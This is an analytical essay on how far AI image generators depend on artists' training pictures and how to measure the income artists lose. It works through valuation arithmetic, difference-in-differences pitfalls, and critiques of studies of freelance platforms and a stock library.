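One way to measure an artist's contribution is to leave her out and see how much worse the generator becomes. The leave-one-out value of artist i is:

v(i) = quality with all data − quality without artist i

The same formula works for a group G:

v(G) = quality with all data − quality without group G

Suppose that an illustrator has 1,000 pictures in a dataset the size of LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion. Her share is one picture in 5.85 million. Suppose also that a third of the dataset, 1.95 billion pictures, is art, and that it comes from 1.95 million artists with 1,000 pictures each. Let quality mean how well the generator handles requests for illustrations, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let it rise with the number of art pictures, m, but more and more slowly:

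quality = 100 × m / (m + 50 million)

With all the art included, quality is 97.5. The table shows how much it falls when different groups are left out.

| Artists left out | Art pictures remaining | Quality | Value of those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,949,999,000 | 97.5 | 0.00000125 |
| Half | 975 million | 95.1 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 19.5 million | 28.1 | 69.4 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |

One artist's work contributes about a millionth of a point, while all the artists' work together contributes 97.5 points. The 1.95 million individual values add up to only 2.4 points because each is calculated on the assumption that all the other artists' work stays, and their pictures can substitute for hers.

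The 50 million in the formula is invented, but real generators also seem to gain little from more pictures once they have enough. Gokaslan and colleagues' samples are one sign of this, and their results suggest that the gains may level off even sooner than in the formula.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, tested directly how a generator's output changes when one source of training pictures, such as an artist, is left out. Retraining a generator without each artist in turn would take too much computation, so they trained about two dozen small generators on different, overlapping halves of the data and averaged their output. To simulate an artist's absence, they switched off every generator that had trained on her work. Their largest art collection had 50,000 pictures by 2,108 artists. Across all their datasets, removing any one source changed the output less as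 the training set grew. They estimate that the change would be imperceptible at 100 million pictures, but they extrapolate from at most about 163,000 and did not test removing groups of sources. They also found that, with large training sets, removing the training picture that looked most like a generated one often changed almost nothing. A generated picture's resemblance to an illustrator's drawing is therefore not enough to show that the drawing caused it.

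Claims for individual payment look weak on this measure. Suppose each point of quality is worth $1 million a year to the developer. Our illustrator would receive $1.25 a year under the leave-one-out rule, while an equal share of the group's value would be $50. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each person's contribution over every order in which the group could have assembled, also gives $50 here, because the artists are interchangeable. Paying by leave-one-out would let the developer keep about $95 million of the $97.5 million the art is worth. But the collective claim needs nearly everyone to take part. In the example, if half of all artists withdrew together, quality would fall by only 2.4 points.

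An individual artist's claim is much stronger if quality means how well the generator imitates that artist. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures this takes. They counted how often hundreds of artists' work appeared in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 1,000 pictures in each artist's style, and looked for the count at which the resemblance jumped. The jump came at between 112 and 241 pictures, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion and on whether the artists were classical or modern. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. The threshold is approximate because the researchers compared different artists instead of retraining the model with more or fewer pictures by the same one, which they estimated could cost $10 million for a single artist.

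The illustrator with 1,000 pictures is well past that threshold if the captions name her. If customers type her name, they get a product that would not exist without her pictures.

### Whether the dependence continues after training

Unlike a louse, which has to keep feeding on its host, a trained image generator would keep working if nobody drew again. Developers may still need new pictures to train the next model, but much of what they could now collect from the web is AI-generated.

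Early research suggested that models trained on AI output would deteriorate badly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive generations of image models on the output of earlier ones. The results lost quality or variety unless each generation's training data included enough fresh real pictures. Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar decline in language models in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Rare things disappeared first, and later generations became increasingly distorted.

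Both studies included setups that replaced the real data with generated data, which a sensible developer would not do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error after n generations equals the first generation's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum never exceeds about 1.64, so the error levels off, whereas it keeps growing when generated data replaces the real data. Their experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern.

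Developers now add generated pictures to training data on purpose. About 13% of MONET is generated, and Aubin and colleagues found that moderate amounts helped their model follow prompts more closely. Generated pictures are still a poor substitute for real ones in other uses. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, a 2026 study, an object-recognition program correctly identified objects in real photographs 73% of the time after training on real photographs, 45.5% after training on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about 10% after training on pictures from Qwen, a newer generator. The study didn't test image generators trained on generated pictures, but it suggests that even attractive generated pictures leave out much of the variety in real ones.

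Developers therefore seem to need a stock of real pictures, but they can reuse the one they already have. They need living artists for new work, because an old collection contains no recent fashions, products or styles. Gokaslan and colleagues list the age of their Flickr pictures as a limitation. If developers do need new work, artists who withdraw their pictures could make future models worse.

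### Findings that would refute dependence

To refute the claim that generators need human art, someone would have to build a generator and all its components without any, and clients would have to choose its illustrations as often as those of current generators. Ren and colleagues' generator would not meet this test, because they first showed it examples of an artist's work.

The claim that developers needed to take pictures without consent would be wrong if a licensed model could match a scraped model of the same size and budget on the jobs that illustrators do. The licensed model's captions, components and any generated pictures used in training would also have to be made without unlicensed work. CommonCanvas comes close to refuting that claim for the generators of 2022. Developers would still have used the pictures, but such a result would mean that they could have built the same product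 by asking.

There would be reason to doubt that image generators still depend on artists if several generations of models trained without any new human pictures performed as well as models trained with them, including on subjects and styles that appeared after the older pictures were collected.

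## Choosing a comparison that can show lost income

If an illustrator earned $30,000 in 2021 and $24,000 in 2024, image generators may not be the reason for the drop. Her best client may have gone bankrupt, or she may have cut her hours to look after a parent. Parasitism requires artists to end up worse off than they would have been otherwise, so an income figure can help only after we choose what situation to compare it with.

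### Three comparison worlds

In an invented example, illustrators' commission income this year would be 100 if nobody had released an image generator. It would be 84 if developers had released only licensed models, and it is 80 in the actual world, where developers trained on everything they could collect.

These illustrators have lost 20 in income to generators. Only 4 of that is due to training without consent, because they would have lost the other 16 to licensed models anyway. The 20 is the right figure for the harm done by generators, and the 4 for the harm done by using the illustrators' pictures without permission. People on either side can easily quote the figure that suits them and leave out the comparison behind it.

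A third comparison is with a world where the same model was trained without one artist's work. Most illustrators would still earn 80 in that world, because removing one portfolio hardly changes the model. An illustrator whose name customers type into prompts might earn 90. This comparison suits an individual complaint but is almost useless for measuring a whole profession's losses. As with the leave-one-out values, the separate losses could add up to roughly zero even if the artists had together lost a fifth of their income.

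Nobody can observe any of these worlds, and the licensed one takes the most guesswork. If licensed models had quickly matched the scraped ones, the 84 would be 80, and training without consent would have cost illustrators nothing. If they had been poor and three years late, it might be 97, and training without consent would account for 17 of the 20. Licence fees paid to illustrators would raise the figure further. Most studies compare markets that generators affected with markets they affected less, so they estimate something like the 20. A fall in commissions after Midjourney's launch doesn't show how far they would have fallen if Midjourney had licensed its training pictures.

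An artist's income last year doesn't show what they would have earned this year without image generators, because demand can change for other reasons. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied orders on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers commission drawings from freelance artists. They note that demand for anime pictures might change every autumn when students start a new term. Someone who compared September with November would then mistake this seasonal change for an effect of image generators.

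### Picking the outcome

The working test measures livelihood, but most available data cover only part of it.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of commissions | Whether clients order less | Pay, since ten small jobs can bring in less than four large ones |
| Price per commission | Whether artists have to charge less | Jobs that disappeared; the average also drops when many cheap new orders arrive, even if no artist lowers her rate |
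| Yearly income | The total from all of an artist's work | The hours behind it |
| Hours | Pay per hour, when combined with income | Most platforms' data, because few platforms record hours properly |
| Leaving the profession | Losses too large to live with | Smaller losses, and other reasons for leaving |
| Attention, such as views and followers | An early sign that fewer clients will find an artist | Whether the views ever led to paid work |

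A comparison of artists' incomes can give a different result once it accounts for hours worked. Suppose an illustrator completes 10 commissions a month at $200 each, and each takes her 10 hours, so she earns $2,000 for 100 hours, or $20 an hour. Then her price falls to $140 and she takes on 14 commissions a month to compensate. She now earns $1,960, almost the same as before, but she works 140 hours and makes $14 an hour. If she had used a generator to cut each commission to 6 hours, she would have earned the same $1,960 in 84 hours, or more than $23 an hour. A researcher who had only her income would find no difference between these two cases.

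Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, left out hours worked because the freelance platform Upwork gave hours only for jobs paid by the hour, and even those records had gaps. They measured a freelancer's chance of getting any job in a given month separately from the number of jobs and the earnings of those who got at least one. A fall in the chance of getting any job suggests that some freelancers can no longer find work on the platform, while a fall in jobs or earnings means that those still working there are getting less work or income. But they could not see work that freelancers found elsewhere, so someone who replaced her Upwork clients with private ones would look poorer than she was. They cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers work on several platforms.

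Researchers can avoid that gap by using figures for whole occupations. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) relates US artists' employment and earnings to their occupation's exposure, a measure of how much of the work AI can do. These figures are less detailed, though, because an occupation's average mixes people whose clients use generators with people whose clients never will.

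Average price multiplied by the number of orders should equal revenue, so readers can quickly check published results. Zhang and colleagues report that average prices fell 64%, orders rose 121% and revenue rose 56%. But the first two figures give 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80, a 20% fall in revenue. The figures conflict because the regressions used logarithms and the researchers read the results directly as percentages, which works only for small changes. Converted properly, prices fell by about 47%, orders rose by about 235% and revenue rose by about 76%. The researchers also calculated revenue from the lower end of the budgets that customers posted, not from what artists received.

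### How sales can rise while artists' income falls

Substitution takes work from artists, but some buyers of generated pictures would otherwise have bought nothing, so their purchases are market expansion.

Suppose a stock library sells 1,000 pictures a month, all made by people, who earn $1 per sale. After generated pictures arrive, it sells 1,400 a month, half of them generated. Total sales have risen 40%, but sales of human-made pictures have fallen to 700, and the artists' monthly income from them has dropped by $300. If nothing else changed, 300 of the generated pictures replaced human-made ones, and the other 400 expanded the market. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found this pattern in a large stock library, where total sales rose while sales of human-made pictures fell. The library charges the same price for every picture, so competition there shows up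 in the number of sales.

The example doesn't specify who sold the 700 generated pictures. If the original artists had made and sold 400 of them at $1 each, they would earn $1,100 in total, more than before. To find out whether artists lost income, researchers have to follow the artists themselves, not just sales of human-made pictures. Goldberg and Lam counted the artists who uploaded human-made pictures each month, so an illustrator who switched entirely to generated ones would count as a departure even if her income had doubled.

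New demand is more likely to reach artists on a commission platform, because artists still fulfil the orders. A customer who would never have paid full price for a portrait of her game character might pay an illustrator a third of that price to generate one and correct the hands. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the growth on Mihuashi to cheap personal orders like these. Some substitution on these platforms is harder to detect, because a client who generates his own mascot never posts a job. The lost order lowers the platform's total only slightly, and orders from new customers can easily hide the loss.

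### Difference-in-differences

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of generators with everything else that changed. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing the rest by subtracting the change in a similar but less affected group:

effect = (artists after − artists before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose illustrators' average monthly income falls from $2,000 to $1,700 after a generator's launch, while the comparison group's falls from $2,000 to $1,900. Looking only at illustrators, we would estimate that the generator reduced their income by $300 a month. But the comparison group lost $100 for reasons unrelated to generators, and illustrators would presumably have lost that much anyway, so the estimated loss from the generator is $200 a month.

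The researcher's main job is to find a believable comparison group. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers who sell design, image editing and art with freelancers in less affected occupations. Zhang and colleagues studied the effects of a leak in October 2022, when hackers released an anime picture generator belonging to the company NovelAI and anyone in China could run it for free. Zhang's team compared orders for full-body anime characters, which the generator drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought it would draw badly. Goldberg and Lam used a rule at the stock library they studied, which accepted generated pictures except those featuring real brands.

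*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the estimate depends above all on "parallel trends", the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. This assumption may hold in dollars but not in percentages, or the reverse. Suppose illustrators' income falls from $2,000 to $1,700, while the comparison group's falls from $1,000 to $950, or by 5%. If illustrators would also have lost $50 without the event, they would have earned $1,950, so their loss from the event is $250. If they would have lost 5%, they would have earned $1,900, and the loss is $200. Neither choice is obviously right, so a careful researcher reports both.

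The method also assumes that nobody reacts before the event. The stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied announced in December 2022 that it would accept generated pictures, and began doing so six months later. Uploads of human-made pictures fell soon after the announcement. If the illustrators' income in the earlier example had already fallen to $1,900 by the launch, and a researcher used that as the "before" figure, the estimate would be (1,700 − 1,900) + 100 = −100, half the true loss. Goldberg and Lam dealt with this by separately estimating the effect in the months between announcement and launch.

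### Ways the estimate can go wrong

Sometimes the two groups were drifting apart long before the event. If illustrators had been losing $100 a year more than the comparison group since 2019, half of the $200 would come from that earlier trend. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* raises this objection to a study of freelance job posts by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu. Growth in posts for image work had peaked in January 2021, more than a year before the public could use DALL-E 2 or Midjourney. Generators may still have caused a loss, but the earlier slowdown makes its size hard to estimate.

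The usual check is to plot both groups for several years before the launch and test whether their paths differ. Roth and colleagues explain why passing this test proves little. If the groups are drifting apart just fast enough for the test to catch it half the time, and the drift continues at the same pace after the launch, it will also produce a false effect about half the time, compared with the 5% that researchers usually accept. Two groups can also move together for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the launch. Roth and colleagues repeat a joke example in which boys and girls grow at the same rate until about age 13, when boys pull ahead, although bar mitzvahs don't make boys taller.

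Researchers can instead require evidence that any earlier drift was small. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applies this stricter test to a 2004 study of policing and crime and casts doubt on its results, because a drift that ordinary tests missed could explain them. Researchers can also ask how large a later drift would have to be to account for the whole result. If the income gap between illustrators and the comparison group had never changed by more than $50 from one year to the next, it would take a drift four times as large to account for a $200 loss. That would be fairly reassuring in a quiet year, but less so in 2022.

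The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a month before OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, as the pandemic boom in online spending was fading. These events bias the comparison only if they affected illustrators' income more than the comparison group's. They may well have, because start-ups and game studios that rely on cheap borrowing commission a lot of art. Researchers can check this by looking at artists whose work generators cannot do, such as muralists. If muralists' income fell as much as book illustrators' did in the same months, the economy is a more likely cause than image generators.

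Hui and colleagues found similar falls after the launches of image generators in spring 2022 and ChatGPT that November, in different occupations. They argue that this makes a coincidence less likely, and it does, but interest rates were rising at both dates. They also compared freelancers with their own results in the same months a year earlier. This removes the effect of summer holidays but not the effect of the boom ending, because the earlier year for the image generators was 2021, when the boom was still going.

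Generators can also reduce the comparison group's income. Suppose that in the first example, displaced illustrators moved into the comparison group's line of work and pushed down its pay, causing $50 of its $100 fall. Without generators the group would have lost only $50, so illustrators would have earned $1,950 and their true loss is $250 rather than the estimated $200. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, gives the general rule that a spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If generators had instead raised the comparison group's income by $50, the group would have lost $150 without them, and the illustrators' true loss would be $150.

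The most similar comparison group is usually the most likely to satisfy parallel trends, but it is also the one that displaced artists are most likely to join. Butts gives an example from an American anti-poverty programme that offered incentives to businesses. Researchers who compared neighbourhoods in the programme with others less than 1,000 feet away found no significant effect. Others compared them with neighbourhoods that had applied unsuccessfully, most of them far away, and found that poverty fell. Butts suggests that the benefits may have spilled over into the nearby neighbourhoods, which would have hidden the programme's effect in the first comparison.

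A researcher studying illustrators could compare them with both a near group, such as graphic designers, and a far one, such as bookkeepers who freelance on the same platform. If the near group's income falls more than the far group's, spillover is a likely explanation. But the far group must be unaffected by AI, and AI has also hurt bookkeepers since ChatGPT's release. Even the more elaborate version of the method in *Three's a crowd* (2026) requires some comparison units that the spillover never reaches.

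Small samples cause a different kind of mistake, because they can hide a moderate loss. Suppose a researcher compares 50 illustrators with 50 other people, and individual changes in monthly income have a standard deviation of $1,000, which is plausible for freelancers. The standard error of the estimate is √(1,000²/50 + 1,000²/50) = $200. If the estimated loss is $200, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $592 to a gain of $192. The researcher would report "no significant effect", although the data are consistent with a loss of more than a quarter of illustrators' income. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval would run from a loss of $239 to a loss of $161. Detecting a $200 loss four times out of five takes about 400 people in each group.

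*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) reports little effect on image-related freelance work after the release of the first public image generator. This is evidence against harm only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out losses that artists would care about.

A large number of orders doesn't help if they all come from two groups. Zhang and colleagues had 197,068 orders, but their main comparison was between one category of drawing and another. A hit game that increased demand for anime characters that winter would have looked like an effect of the generator. Some of their published standard errors are around two quadrillionths because the usual formula breaks down with only two groups, not because the estimates are precise.

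The artists whom generators hurt most may drop out of the data. Suppose four artists earn 10, 20, 30 and 40, an average of 25, and generators cut each income by a tenth, to 9, 18, 27 and 36. The lowest earner then gives up and takes another job. The remaining three earn 27 on average, so the average has risen even though everybody lost money.

Following the same people corrects the mistake. The average income of the three who stayed fell from 30 to 27, a loss of 10%. If we count the artist who quit as now earning nothing from art, the average for all four fell from 25 to 20.25, a loss of 19%. The 19% figure is fair only if she would have stayed without generators, so the researcher also needs to know how many people left the comparison group.

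Goldberg and Lam also found that the average quality of newly uploaded human-made pictures rose after the stock library changed its policy, and they infer that weaker artists had left. Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". Hui and colleagues took their list of freelancers from Upwork in April 2023, a year after DALL-E 2 appeared, so the list leaves out anyone who had closed their account by then. If those freelancers had lost more than the ones who stayed, the study's estimate of the damage is too small.

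Statistical methods can address part of this problem. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2022) uses people's earlier outcomes to correct for those who drop out. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) provides a test for whether changes in who is in the sample are distorting the result. When the membership does change, *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to say whom the estimate describes. An estimate from the artists who remain describes only those artists and should not be presented as the effect on the whole profession.

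### A checklist for judging a study

1. Which comparison world does the claim need? If it is about training without consent, a comparison with no generators at all will overstate the loss whenever licensed models would have taken some of the work.
2. Does the outcome say anything about an artist's yearly income and hours, or only about orders, prices or clicks?
3. Do the figures follow artists, including those who now use generators, or only human-made pictures?
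4. How did the two groups move in the years before the launch, and how large a drift would overturn the result?
5. What else happened around the launch, and would it have hit artists harder than the comparison group?
6. Could displaced artists have moved into the comparison group's work, or could generators have changed it directly?
7. How wide is the confidence interval, and how many separate groups does it rest on?
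8. Did the researchers count people who quit, in both groups?
9. What result would the researchers have accepted as evidence that there was no harm?

The last question needs an answer before anyone sees the data. Suppose artists and developers agree that a loss of less than $100 a month, 5% of a $2,000 income, is too small to matter. Researchers then follow several thousand illustrators for three years, including everyone who quits, along with a comparison group that generators barely touched. If the 95% confidence interval for the effect on monthly income ran from a loss of $40 to a gain of $60, and the illustrators' hours did not increase, that would be strong evidence that generators had not harmed those illustrators in those years. It would also defeat the charge of parasitism for that group, however heavily the generators depended on their pictures.

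The findings of Zhang and colleagues point that way, since revenue rose and artists who had joined Mihuashi before the leak completed 97% of the orders after it. But their data stop in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, and don't include individual artists' hours or income.

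## Reading the evidence on commissions and image sales

Zhang and colleagues found that revenue rose on a site where private customers order drawings of their own characters. On general freelance sites and in stock libraries, businesses do much of the buying. Researchers who studied those markets mostly found that artists lost work, but their estimates of the loss range from nothing measurable to about a third of sales.

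### Jobs and earnings on Upwork

Hui and colleagues estimated the effect of image generators from the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers. They compared design and art freelancers with those in less affected occupations, before and after April 2022. The average freelancer in the sample started a job every two or three months and earned about $230 a month on the site, so Upwork probably provided only part of a living for most of them.

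After April 2022, the design and art freelancers started 2.1% fewer jobs a month than the comparison group (standard error 0.5 points) and earned 5.2% less (standard error 1.9 points, 95% confidence interval 1.5% to 8.9%). At their average income, 5.2% is about $12 a month. A separate analysis of writers, editors and proofreaders after ChatGPT's launch found 2.0% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings.

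The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the average freelancer started no job in about three months out of four. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large amounts and equals zero at zero. On this scale, losing all of a month's income counts as a larger drop in cents than in dollars. Measuring in cents would have turned the 5.2% into roughly 11%. The chance of starting any job in a given month doesn't depend on the unit. It fell by 1.4 percentage points (standard error 0.3), against an average of 24%, so about 6% fewer of these freelancers found new work in a typical month.

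The earnings estimate also depends on statistical controls for each freelancer's ratings, past jobs and past income. Without them, the loss shrinks to 2.2%, with a standard error of 2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fall in the number of jobs grows to 3.2% and remains clear. When Hui and colleagues compared image freelancers' results with the same freelancers' results a year earlier, they estimated a 17% loss of earnings. There is good evidence that these freelancers got fewer jobs, but much weaker evidence of how much money they lost.

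Hui and colleagues compared image freelancers on six signs of quality and found that better freelancers did not lose significantly less work on any of them. Those with higher past earnings, more demanding past jobs or a better success rate lost significantly more. A top-rated badge, a high hourly rate or a long list of past jobs made no clear difference. The researchers suggest this happened because generators let less experienced people produce acceptable pictures, while top freelancers kept their prices high.

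Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the team's summary for policymakers, presents the heavier losses of top freelancers as an established finding. The original paper calls the evidence suggestive, which is the safer reading. Even if generators had removed the same percentage of everyone's jobs, the busiest freelancers would have appeared to lose most on the researchers' scale, because a freelancer who was getting no work had none to lose. The results show that quality did not protect image freelancers, but they do not show that it made things worse for them.

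The data cover only the first six to eight months after each launch, and the losses were still growing at the end. Hui and colleagues also could not separate clients who stopped hiring from freelancers who stopped looking for work.

### Job postings for design and 3D modelling

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job postings rather than freelancers' earnings. They collected 1.39 million posts from a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023 and grouped them by the skills requested. They compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, video services and audio services, which they call manual-intensive. In the year after July 2022, when the public could first use the new generators, postings for image work fell 17% relative to manual-intensive work, with falls of 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling.

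Their averages for each category, measured as the logarithm of weekly postings per country, are enough to reproduce the result.

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

Log postings for image work fell by 0.34 on average, and those for manual work fell by about 0.15. The difference of 0.19 is a 17% loss relative to manual work. Postings fell in every category, and the absolute fall in image work was nearly 30%. The relative loss also depends on the comparison group. It would be about 9% against data entry alone and about 24% against audio services alone.

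Using logarithms may exaggerate the gap. In many weeks a small country had no postings in a category, and because zero has no logarithm, the usual remedy is to add one to every count first. Equal percentage declines then produce different changes in the logarithm. With a 30% decline, a category that drops from 100 postings a week to 70 falls by 0.35, while one that drops from one posting every week to one in seven weeks out of ten falls by only 0.21. Audio services is the smallest category and graphic design the largest, so an equal percentage decline everywhere would have looked like a relative loss for designers. When Demirci and colleagues used a method that works with the counts themselves, the estimate was 12%.

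Their figures for each category's share of all postings suggest an even smaller effect. Graphic design and 3D modelling together went from 27.6% of the platform's postings to 30.2%, while the manual categories went from 12.2% to 13.5%. Both shares rose because postings for writing and software fell faster. If every posting counts equally, image work lost only about 1% relative to manual work. The 17% therefore describes the average country's market and may be a poor guide to the total number of jobs.

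### Whether postings were already falling

Plagiarism Today objects that growth in image postings had peaked in January 2021, but the objection holds only if image work was already falling faster than manual work.

Demirci and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the image generators launched. From July 2021, the monthly gap between them stayed close to its starting level, and a joint test of those months found no significant difference (p = 0.73). When they tested an earlier, false launch date, they found no effect. They also estimated a loss of 16% using a weighted comparison group that had moved in step with image work before the launch. When they used only data from before ChatGPT's release, they estimated a loss of 13%, so ChatGPT cannot explain the whole fall.

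These checks answer the simple version of the objection. But the data include only one year before the launch, all of it after the peak, and an analysis of five categories could easily miss a moderate drift. The small number of categories also makes the main estimate imprecise. Its standard error is 0.049 on the log scale, and an interval adjusted for having only five categories runs from a loss of about 5% to a loss of about 28%.

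Other events may also have reduced postings. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* mentions the crisis in the games industry, which employs many 3D modellers. The 3D result is also less robust than the graphic design result. One of the team's four methods gives a loss of about 3% for 3D work, which is not statistically significant, and 17% for graphic design.

### A study with no clear effect

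In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues also used data from a leading freelance platform, covering September 2021 to August 2023. They divided its jobs into small markets by skill and compared image-related markets with markets that had little exposure to language models. One analysis runs from July 2022, when the first public image generator appeared, to November 2022. Another starts with ChatGPT's launch, in case the publicity drew more people to image tools. The table gives the changes on a logarithmic scale, where −0.054 is a fall of about 5%, with standard errors in brackets.

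| Outcome in image-related markets | After the first public image generator | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −0.002 (0.040) | −0.054 (0.034) |
| Freelancers' bids | +0.085 (0.057) | −0.062 (0.047) |
| Total value of transactions | −0.150 (0.139) | −0.078 (0.096) |

Postings and bids look worse after ChatGPT's release, while the value of transactions looks slightly better, but none of these changes is statistically significant. The later analysis measures only further change, because its "before" period already includes several months when image generators were available.

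Liu and colleagues suggest that image tools were not yet powerful enough to affect a wide range of jobs. Their figures for job postings in the first months support this, with a 95% interval from an 8% fall to an 8% rise. Their figures for money are too uncertain to support it, since the interval for transactions runs from a 34% fall to a 13% rise. These data can't rule out that freelancers lost a third of their income from image work.

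The findings of Liu and colleagues and of Hui and colleagues are compatible, although *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) treats them as contradictory. Only Hui and colleagues found a significant loss, but their estimates, a 2% fall in jobs and a 5% fall in earnings, are well within Liu and colleagues' intervals. The 13% fall in postings that Demirci and colleagues found before ChatGPT is harder to reconcile with those intervals, though the two teams used different comparison groups.

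### Sales at a stock library

Goldberg and Lam could observe substitution more directly, because generated and human-made pictures competed in the same search results at the same price. Their study, published by the Marketing Science Institute in 2025 as Report No. 25-129, covers more than 3.2 million pictures by about 62,000 artists, sorted into 1,841 narrow search terms such as "road rage". The comparison group was 395 brand-name terms, for which the library did not allow generated pictures.

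The table shows how the other terms changed relative to the brand terms once the library accepted generated pictures.

| Monthly outcome | All pictures | Human-made pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists | +89% | −22% |
| New pictures that sold | +48% | −32% |

Waikar and the study's introduction give smaller figures for market growth, 78% more pictures and 39% more sales. Both figures are changes in logarithms that the researchers mistook for percentages, the same error that affected Zhang and colleagues' results.

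The fall in sales of human-made pictures is more certain than the growth in total sales. Goldberg and Lam knew whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that each sale happened in the month of upload. When they instead spread the sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the estimated rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%. The estimated fall in human-made sales hardly changed, at 34%. In May 2026 Goldberg presented revised estimates, which the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) lists as an 82% rise in total sales and a 28% fall in human-made ones. Across these estimates, the fall in human-made sales ranges from 28% to 34%, while the rise in total sales ranges from 13% to 82%.

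Artists receive 33% of the net price of a licence, which is $1 per picture on a plan that costs $30 for ten. At fixed prices, a 28% fall in sales means about 28% less income from new human-made pictures. In the revised estimates, the number of active artists making pictures without AI fell by 29%, about as much as sales, so those who stayed sold roughly as many pictures each as before. Most of the loss therefore fell on people who stopped uploading human-made pictures, some of whom may have switched to generated ones.

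Goldberg and Lam argue that weaker artists left the market, but sales of human-made pictures also became concentrated among fewer sellers. They take this as a sign that some who left had held a substantial share of the market. Sales of human-made pictures fell by about 23% for search terms with few pictures and about 38% for terms with many.

Buyers had a wider choice and bought more. The 2025 paper found that generated pictures added variety and that purchased pictures scored slightly higher on quality, measured by a computer model's estimate of how likely a picture was to sell. Goldberg's 2026 summary, however, describes generated pictures as heavily clustered around similar content, which may limit their value, while human artists moved into niches.

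The estimate probably leaves out some substitution. A magazine that cancelled its subscription and made its own pictures with Midjourney would have stopped buying both brand pictures and ordinary ones, and the comparison would have subtracted much of that loss. The study also counts each picture as sold at most once, so it provides little evidence about older pictures, which can keep earning for years.

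### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things, such as job postings and paid jobs. In Demirci and colleagues' data, as few as a quarter of postings led to a hire. Suppose a site has 1,000 postings for illustrations and 250 lead to paid work. If 130 postings disappear, but only 10 of those would have led to a hire, postings fall by 13% and paid jobs by 4%. Clients who posted without a firm plan to hire may have been the first to try a generator instead.

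The stock library could also plausibly show a larger loss than freelance sites. A freelancer can use a generator to finish an order faster and still collect the fee, and nobody would record that as lost work. But when a library customer picks a generated picture, the artist whose picture they would otherwise have chosen receives nothing.

The period each study covers also matters. Hui and colleagues' data end in April 2023, and the data in the other two freelance studies end that summer. Goldberg and Lam's data continue into 2024. By then, the generators had improved and the library had been selling generated pictures for months.

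Generated pictures clearly replaced some human-made ones in the stock library. Freelance clients probably also used image generators instead of hiring designers for some small, self-contained jobs. The size of that loss is uncertain, but the evidence better supports a fall of a few percent in jobs than a fall of 17%.

### Figures for 2025 and 2026

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Upwork. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, art and illustration fell from 1.24% to 1.10% of the site's postings, a relative drop of about 11%. Graphic, editorial and presentation design fell only slightly, from 10.61% to 10.47%. Video and animation grew from 8.60% to 9.98%, and 3D modelling rose slightly.

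Illustration's share of Upwork job postings therefore fell, while the shares of many other kinds of visual work did not. But the number of illustration jobs would still have risen if total postings had grown by more than about 13%. The figures also cannot show that generators caused the change, because there is no comparison group. The researchers work for OpenAI, which sells an image generator, and Upwork, which earns money when clients hire freelancers. Both companies benefit from the researchers' conclusion that AI still leaves a role for freelancers who do creative production.

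The growth of video work raises a further doubt about Demirci and colleagues' estimate. Their comparison group included video services, whose share of postings was already rising in 2022 and 2023. If online video was growing for reasons unrelated to image generators, the comparison made design look worse than it should have.

Chin and colleagues also found that art and illustration made up 5.9% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, more than five times their share of Upwork postings. Many people evidently ask a chatbot for help with pictures, but the figure doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have paid an artist.

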